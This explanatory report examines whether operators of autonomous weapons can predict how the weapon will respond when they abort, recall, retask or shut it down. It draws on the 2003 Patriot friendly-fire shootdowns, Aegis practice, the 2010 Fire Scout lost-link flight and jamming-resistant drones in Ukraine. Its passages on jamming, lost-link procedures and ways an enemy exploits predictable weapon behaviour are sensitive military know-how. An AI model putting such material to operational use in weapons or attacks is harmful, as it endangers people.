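# Whether military operators know how an autonomous weapon will respond when they intervene

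## What an operator needs to know before intervening

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow defensive tasks. Some air-defence batteries can fire on incoming missiles by themselves, and active protection systems do the same for tanks. Loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, can circle over an area until they detect a radar and then dive on it. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that most autonomous weapons run on simple, fixed rules. Unlike the operator of a remotely piloted drone, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know at launch what the specific target will be, or exactly when and where the attack will happen.

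The operator is the person who activates, watches or directs the weapon during a mission. In almost all the systems the ICRC surveyed, an operator could still intervene after activation. Being able to intervene gives the operator control only if the weapon then does what the operator expects. Diplomats have argued since 2014 about how much control people must keep. In mid-November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Days later, a UN conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition.

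### Who acts, and when

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out the three usual ways of dividing the work between person and machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine finds a target but must wait for a person to approve each attack. A weapon that can work only this way falls outside the definition above. With a human "on the loop", the weapon keeps attacking unless a supervisor halts it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can supervise or correct the weapon after launch, usually because it is out of contact. Anti-radar weapons show how similar these arrangements can be. An aircrew fires the HARM missile at a particular radar, whereas the Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area and picks the radar itself.

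One weapon can also move between arrangements. Its operating mode determines which actions it takes by itself and which need human input, and many air-defence systems let the crew change the mode as the situation changes.

For Scharre, effective control requires that the operator can predict what the system will do in its environment, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it does. The damage a failing weapon can do depends heavily on the time between the failure and the correction. A steering wheel in a self-driving car is useful at low speed with an attentive driver, but Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control" in dense motorway traffic when the driver is looking elsewhere. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same phrase for oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

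### Five orders, and what settles the response

An intervention is any operator action meant to change what the weapon is doing. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for a temporary change after which the automation resumes. The simplest is a pause, and more demanding ones include taking over the controls for a while or changing a threshold in the software. Herrmann argues that people can intervene only if they can tell what effect the intervention will have, and this condition also applies to weapons. Whether the operator of an autonomous weapon can tell depends on the order given.

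- Withholding fire depends mainly on the operating mode. If the weapon waits for approval, an operator withholds fire by doing nothing. If it fires unless someone vetoes the attack, doing nothing lets it fire.
- An abort calls off an attack already under way, so the response turns on whether the weapon has passed the point of no return, after which it can no longer break off. Delay makes that point hard to judge. Suppose the video reaches the operator two seconds late and the command takes one second to travel. An abort that looks one second early on the screen then arrives two seconds late.
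- A recall tells the weapon to come back. It needs a working communications link, and without one the weapon follows its lost-link procedure, the behaviour that someone programmed for a communications failure before launch. Even when the order gets through, the operator has to know whether the weapon may still attack targets that it detects on the way home.
- Retasking gives the weapon a new target or area. On a simple system the new coordinates may replace the old ones or join a queue behind them. A system that plans its own route to a goal has to turn the order into a new plan, and "search the northern sector" could mean abandoning the southern one or returning to it later.
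- Shutting down sounds final, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Designers therefore choose a fail-safe, a state such as idling or returning to base that the system should enter when something goes wrong. The ICRC warns that an immediate stop can be more dangerous than waiting.

The software version matters to all five, because an update can change any of these behaviours without changing how the controls look. The ICRC observes that a software upgrade alone could make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

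### Contested missions and contested environments

Here, a contested mission is one that the operator is trying to stop or change while the system is carrying it out. Soldiers more often speak of a contested environment, in which an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system and its communications. Either can occur without the other. If a drone on a quiet test range has a perfect link but flies on after an abort order, its mission is contested but its environment is not. Only the environment is contested when a drone flies through heavy jamming to a target its operator still wants destroyed.

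Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes control in terms of observability (the operator can see the system's status), predictability (the operator understands how it behaves) and directability (the operator can influence it). Jamming can remove observability and directability at the same time. An operator who sends an abort and gets no reply cannot tell whether the order was lost, whether the weapon obeyed and its reply was lost, or whether the order arrived too late. If the link is too poor to ask again, the mission ends however the weapon's programming ends it, and the operator can rely only on what they already know about that programming.

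An enemy can also deceive the weapon, which may then respond to a false picture of its surroundings even though the link works perfectly. Researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and made the image-recognition software used in self-driving cars misread it as a speed-limit sign. The ICRC notes that in war, a user can assume the enemy is constantly trying such tricks. Scharre adds that an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. A weapon that always breaks off when it loses its link would reassure its operator, but the enemy could then easily stop every attack by cutting the link.

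### Reliable is not the same as predictable

The ICRC defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as knowledge of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. It distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which the system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing what will result. An anti-personnel landmine may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, which makes it reliable and, in the narrow sense, predictable. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The same holds for a loitering munition that attacks only one type of radar, because its user cannot say which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

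An operator may learn little from a weapon's reliability figure about how it will respond to an intervention. In a hypothetical case, a loitering drone completes 990 of 1,000 missions without a failure, so it is 99 per cent reliable. On twelve of those missions, the crew sent an abort order over a good link while the drone was still searching, and each time it turned for home. Now an operator sends an abort order after the drone has begun its dive. The drone might pull up and return to base, or it might pull up, cancel only that attack and resume its search, because its programmers used "abort" to mean ending the attack and the operator means ending the mission. The operator cannot tell from the record which it will do, since nobody has ever sent the order at that stage. If late aborts occur once in a thousand missions, the drone could respond wrongly to every one and its reliability would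 fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Even an ordinary abort is less certain to work than it seems. If a drone obeys twelve abort orders in a row, that rules out only failure rates above roughly 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A drone that ignored 22 per cent of abort orders would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of obeying all twelve.

According to Scharre, most complex systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, so the common view that they are simply unpredictable is mistaken. But operators do not know where those conditions end. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Everyone knew about the line, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to crossing it.

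Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, another UNIDIR study, pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that an AI system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A system can have one quality without the other. The ICRC compares software that learns by trial and error to a drop of water landing on an unknown mountain. Anyone who understands gravity can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but nobody can predict its route. The two organisations use these terms differently, since the ICRC's narrow predictability, which means knowing the process, is close to what UNIDIR calls understandability. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, a news item on Holland Michel's study, says there is too little clarity about what part either quality plays in complying with international law, or how to measure the right amount.

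Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) write in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that users need to understand a weapon well enough to predict its operation and foreseeable consequences in the circumstances at hand, but do not need deep knowledge of its inner workings. They caution, however, that when a complex system fails, shallow knowledge can produce what engineers call automation surprise, in which the operator struggles to work out what is going on. "What is it doing?" is reportedly one of the more common questions in airline cockpits. This caution matters for intervention because a failing weapon is one that an operator would want to stop.

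### The operator's working picture

In those seconds, an operator relies on a mental model, a picture of what the system is doing and what it will do next. Puscas treats building a good mental model before using the system as a fundamental requirement. An operator's model can fail in at least three ways.

Operators sometimes don't know how a weapon will respond because nobody taught them. Inadequate training was a factor in 2003, when the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Boulanin and colleagues want training to cover a weapon's limits and rare "edge cases" as well as its normal operation. That may be difficult to achieve. One expert told Puscas that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and have difficulty being open about its weaknesses.

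An operator's mental model may also be out of date, accurate only for an earlier version of the software. People facing a new interface fall back on habits from the old one, which trainers call habit transfer. Retraining at each release would help with ordinary updates. Software that keeps learning in the field is harder to keep up with, because its behaviour can drift between releases and vary from place to place.

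An operator's understanding of the system can also be correct until the system's state changes and the operator misses it. Early studies of automated driving found a dangerous region between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they believed the car was handling more than it was at that moment. An operator can make the same mistake with a weapon that has changed operating mode. The operator needs a display that makes the current mode and the automation's limits hard to miss. More training would do little to prevent this mistake.

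Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes all three harder to catch. Boulanin and colleagues report that people monitor a system less closely the more reliable they believe it to be. Puscas describes the resulting "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves its supervisors less able to take over when they must. A 99 per cent record therefore doesn't show how the weapon will respond to an abort, and it also makes the crew less likely to ask.

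Operators can trust a system too much or too little, and telling the two faults apart can be difficult even decades later. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. Puscas blames over-trust in Aegis, along with a confusing display that made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship. Boulanin and colleagues cite the same shootdown as a famous case of under-trust, in which operators ignore or override what a system correctly reports. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether the crew should have relied on Aegis less or more.

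## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. British and American investigators both found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. But misplaced trust does not fully explain the loss of the F/A-18. According to the most detailed account, an officer gave an order that was meant to prepare for a launch but instead caused one.

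### From radar track to launch

Two soldiers control a Patriot battery's fire from a cabin on the back of a truck, and a battalion command centre supervises several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It compares the track with stored criteria, such as speed and flight path, and classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The system also sends a coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

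According to MIT Technology Review, the crew see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon shows little of the evidence behind it. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, described in *Blue On Blue* (2004) how an operator could check whether a supposed missile was flying at a missile's speed by pressing a tab to call up more data on the track.

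What happens next depends on which of two operating modes the system is in. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes both in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The crew can still abort a missile in flight. A launcher can fire only when it is at "ready", not on standby.

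Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley calls the mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to work through each step, and the Army was confident in the results. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes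 an operator who switches to automatic as trading control to the computer, and it is hard to know when to take it back.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they reflected the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

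The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their Patriot missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

An answer to the encrypted IFF query would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew knew little about what else was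 flying nearby.

According to the ministry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds, but his example is a ballistic-missile engagement, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile. The one-minute figure is probably better, because the RAF board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

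A crew with a minute to decide can wait for part of it, while ten seconds is barely enough to read a screen. The board thought that if this crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire might therefore have saved the aircraft. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early, and this crew's training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms.

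The ministry's summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in that mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. If the Tornado shootdown was one of them, the crew had to approve the launch, a step that is supposed to prevent such mistakes.

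### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could pick a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s near Karbala were heading back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official version from a US Central Command summary. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, where staff also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a battery nearer the front detected it too, and its crew decided that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were defending. Each report made the others more convincing. Riggs's unnamed sources add that the display showed a launch point in Iraq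 and an impact point on the second battery's own position. The symbol did not resemble any false track the soldiers had seen.

With seconds left, according to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged. Riggs reports that two missiles were in the air before anyone could check the track's speed. The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. It looked on the crew's screens as if they had destroyed an enemy missile.

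The effect of the order depended on the operating mode:

| Operating mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at a track that meets the criteria, unless an operator halts it |

The order moved the battery from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right, but the director seems to have expected it to move to the top right.

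This account mostly holds up. Hawley's team studied the inquiry documents, and Riggs had already reported the same mechanism in February 2004, with sources saying that the order "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. In Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The versions may be compatible, since Hawley calls the order tantamount to an order to engage, and an official condensing a long inquiry could easily have described it as one. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which makes an exact reconstruction nearly impossible. Hawley is the only source for what the director intended.

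If Hawley is right, the director did not foresee that bringing the launchers to "ready" would allow the batteries to fire. The new precaution of keeping the launchers on standby contributed to this mistake. In automatic mode, standby held back fire until the launchers were raised, just as semi-automatic mode holds it back until an operator approves. Ordering the launchers to "ready" therefore amounted to giving approval, even though it still sounded like a preparatory step. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the rush, what the order would do in that mode.

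The crew or the director could still have aborted the missiles after launch. An Army board of inquiry later decided that there had been enough evidence to do so, but Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias.

It is still unclear what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and says that nothing was there. In his account, the interceptor reached the area, switched on its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Theodore Postol, a missile-defence critic at MIT, similarly proposed in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking one target in the same operating mode could create a "ghost" missile between them.

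The same night, a battery about 100 miles to the south nearly shot down the other F/A-18. The jet's label on the battery's screen had changed from unknown object to ballistic missile, and the crew had orders to launch. The battery was further back, so its officers had more time to examine the flight data, and they held fire. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. That battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Both accounts come from Riggs's anonymous sources, who believed that the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

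### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley puts the rate of engagements against friendly aircraft at 18 per cent, but eleven events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. Even if they were independent and took place under identical conditions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not independent, since commanders had changed the launcher rules before the F/A-18 engagement because of the Tornado shootdown.

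The shootdown rate also depends on the denominator used. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of major combat, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. There was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties.

Both figures can be right. If the computer mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would be almost perfect at recognising aircraft, but over the month it would still report about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a fifth of its missile warnings would be wrong. The real proportion was probably much higher, because Riggs reports that Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. A crew who had heard only how well the system performed had no reason to expect so many of its warnings to be false.

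### What the crews had practised

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley. He had drafted a paper in 1992 warning against using automatic mode, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

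Hawley's team found that the Army taught crews to fight the air battle in much the same way as it taught them to set up their equipment, as a routine to master. Crews who were good at the drills thought they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", according to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). Crews also had little experience, because the Army tended to put junior people in the key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had atrophied.

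Nobody had taught the crews that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks, although several operational tests had shown it. According to Hawley, developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operator training and tactical procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but never tested whether they could. The newest interceptor, the PAC-3, had been through only four operational tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

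There were more recent warnings too. Before the invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks, but an internal Army report cited by Riggs found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait as soldiers prepared to engage what looked like a ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

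### What the follow-up programme changed

Hawley's team spent five years trying to put its recommendations into practice. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly approve each engagement. Commanders can therefore review the decision before the system fires, and changing a launcher's status no longer causes it to fire.

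Training proved harder to change. Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to have long periods of deliberate practice, in which an expert watches, corrects and explains. They cited an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. They also wanted crews to understand why the system behaves as it does, and backed the Defense Science Board's call for exercises with events that crews had not been briefed on. They thought replaying the events of 2003 would not be enough, because the next anomaly could look different.

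The team tried this approach with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures, and the team was judging a programme it had designed. The Army then let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The Army also kept moving people to new posts before they could become proficient.

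In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software intended to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Part of the problem was that the Army's independent evaluator could delay a system's release until managers had a plan to fix faulty equipment, but could not require a plan to fix faulty training. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

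By 2017, Hawley could cite some improvements. Training included incidents like those in Iraq, and instructors taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

### Automatic in all but name

Hawley concludes from this history that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An operator's approval or veto makes a difference only if the operator sometimes has good grounds to disagree with the computer. A crew who see little more than an icon, and who have learned to trust it, will approve whatever the computer proposes. This automation bias makes semi-automatic mode work much like automatic mode. The Tornado shootdown fits the argument well if a person approved the launch, as seems likely.

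Training evidently wasn't the only thing that decided whether a crew could overrule the computer. The crew who spared the other F/A-18 belonged to the same battalion as the crew who shot down White, and presumably had similar training, but they had more time, and they checked the data and held fire against orders. The officers who ignored 15 apparent missiles the next day had just learned how wrong the system could be. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have had more say without slowing the decision much.

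Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, even good training may not give a crew real control, and how the system divides the work between crew and machine matters more. Hawley describes the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in some complex systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats them as more preventable. It uses them as one of four case studies to argue that military accidents can arise from flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, including a disconnect between users and developers.

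### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system has functions similar to Patriot's, but the Navy has governed it differently. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation's rules and training can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, and both can either leave the decision to fire to a person or fire unless someone stops them. Aegis splits automatic identification into separate functions, which a crew can switch on individually or together. For example, one sends IFF queries within a chosen area, and another removes likely false tracks from the display.

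The larger difference is in how people work with the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns them that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. Patriot crews in 2003 worked under guidance that made automatic engagement the default, and had learned to trust the system without question. Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy's approach as biased towards the human and the Army's as biased towards the system.

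That does not show the Navy's way is safer. Kahn and colleagues themselves cite the USS Vincennes as a counterexample. Like Boulanin and colleagues, they hold that Aegis was right about the airliner and that the ship's crew, under extreme stress, was wrong. The Navy's present practice is partly a response to that disaster. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy then spent more than ten years on research into training and concluded that Aegis crews needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and in working as a team.

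In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 from its own strike group over the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The ship's identification systems reportedly broke down an average of 11 times a day, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

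The comparison has other weaknesses. An Aegis ship has a staffed combat information centre, while a Patriot battery in 2003 had two people in a cabin, sometimes with poor communications. The services may also have faced quite different numbers of friendly aircraft and incoming missiles. Without those numbers, a handful of shootdowns on each side cannot show which set of rules leads to fewer mistakes.

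### What the inquiries concluded

Investigators found many causes for the 2003 shootdowns and punished nobody. Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence, followed the rules and not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed contributory factors including the classification criteria and the Tornado's route home. "No single cause was to blame," the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin told the House of Commons in a written statement (2004).

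The F/A-18 inquiry came closer to blaming an individual. The Army's board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews in both shootdowns had acted as the Army had trained them to. In December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. After the Gettysburg shootdown, by contrast, the Navy relieved the ship's captain of command in January 2025.

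The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed this weakness, and the board's members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. They also found that air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, so they recommended giving operators more oversight and control. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the board's report confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the launch itself did follow the design, because a ready launcher in automatic mode is designed to fire.

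The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists better communications and improved classification software among the changes that followed. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations in the theatre, had acted much sooner. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile can strike before a unit receives permission to fire. Hawley thought the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

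White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. In 2007 White's widow sued the manufacturer, Raytheon, according to a Reuters report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*.

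## Drones that lose contact with their operators, from a 2010 test flight to Ukraine

The Patriot operators could get an order through to their launchers, but a drone's operator controls it over a radio link that can fail. If it does, the drone follows a lost-link procedure that someone programmed before take-off. An operator who knows the procedure can still predict what the drone will do, as long as the software works. In August 2010, the software failed on a US Navy helicopter drone, which flew towards Washington when its crew expected it to return. In Ukraine, jamming breaks links so often that both armies have turned to drones that can finish an attack without a link.

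### What a drone does when the link fails

A drone and its ground station typically exchange short messages constantly, even when the operator isn't giving orders. If the messages stop arriving, the drone's computer starts a timer. The drone usually can't determine whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or a crashed computer on the ground.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If the drone can receive but not transmit, the operator's screen freezes while messages keep reaching the drone. A drone that checks only for incoming messages will then continue its mission, although the operator may assume it has turned for home.

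The timer is there because radio links often drop out for a moment. With a very short timer, a drone would abandon its mission at every flicker. With a long one, it flies on unsupervised, and at 100 kilometres an hour it covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds. When the time is up, the drone does whatever its planners chose:

- Loitering gives the crew time to restore the link but uses up fuel. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes this as the normal response, and adds that crews almost always regain control soon afterwards.
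- Returning to base works well on a test range. In a war, the drone may have to fly back over its own side's air defences.
- Landing or ditching at a chosen spot stops the drone from straying, but may hand it to the enemy.
- Continuing the mission denies the enemy the benefit of jamming. If the drone is an autonomous weapon, it may then attack when nobody can stop it.

Planners can combine these responses. EFF, a digital-rights group, has published an Air Force procedure for the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone. If the Shadow loses communications in flight, it goes to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and waits there. If communications do not return, the operator "will direct" it to a recovery point, where it lands. The procedure does not explain how an operator directs an aircraft that is out of contact. The crew might use a backup link, or the route might already be stored on board.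 An operator would need to know which, because only a backup link would allow a change of plan.

The link may also come back during the procedure. Depending on its design, the drone could resume its mission at once or keep flying home until the operator formally takes over. It could also cancel the procedure when it receives any valid command, since that shows the link works. These differences matter most when jamming repeatedly interrupts the link. An armed drone that resumes its mission on reconnecting could turn back towards a target that its operator believes it has left.

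### The Fire Scout flight of August 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds. The Navy was testing it for reconnaissance in 2010. Some versions could carry rockets or missiles, but it was not an autonomous weapon. On 2 August, one took off from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland to fly a preprogrammed route over a nearby airfield, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

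About 75 minutes into the flight, the operators lost contact with the helicopter, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. They had good reason to expect it back, because it was programmed to return to base. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who told The New York Times, "That did not happen as planned." The Fire Scout flew 23 miles to the north and north-west, into the restricted airspace around the capital, and was about 40 miles from Washington when the crew turned it back. It did correctly transmit the emergency code that tells air-traffic controllers an aircraft has lost communications.

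Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that the helicopter was out of control for about 20 minutes. During that time the North American air-defence command received an alert, and US commanders considered shooting the helicopter down, as a senior admiral disclosed in AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). According to The Register, a US fighter had already shot down an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan after the drone lost contact, failed to follow its safety procedure and headed for the border.

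The Fire Scout's operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", and a rear admiral called it a "software logic flaw". According to The Register, which drew on Aviation Week, a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to start its lost-link procedure, and the software dropped the procedure. If that is right, the operators triggered the failure with a command that would have been harmless at another moment, and they had no way to see how close the helicopter was to starting the procedure. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the effect of the tactical director's order also depended on the state of the system. But a Patriot crew could look up the operating mode, whereas the Fire Scout's crew had lost contact with the aircraft.

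Ordinary flying is unlikely to reveal a flaw of this kind. If operators send one command a minute, and the software mishandles any command arriving within a particular one-second window, about one lost link in 60 would trigger the flaw. A test programme could then go through 40 lost links with an even chance of never seeing it. The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but the chance of finding this flaw depends less on hours flown than on how often the link failed and whether a command arrived at the wrong moment.

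The Navy restricted how it operated the aircraft, wrote a software change and expected to fly again in early September. These measures dealt with how the aircraft responded to losing its link, but the link itself was also poor. The Pentagon's test office had already found that the main control link "is not reliable" in its fiscal year 2009 report (chapter *VTUAV (Fire Scout)*). In 2011 the same office blamed link problems for many of the missions that Fire Scouts flying from a warship failed to complete. Navy officials disputed much of that review, according to Breaking Defense (2011).

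### Why jamming favours drones that need no link

The most common Ukrainian-built drones at the front are small first-person-view craft, steered by a pilot watching live video. Jamming can cut off the pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Software that takes over the last part of the flight lets the drone continue without the pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington think tank, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones could take one or two. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good figures, and the software brought drones only within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point. Even half the reported gain would give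 an army short of soldiers a strong reason to want the software.

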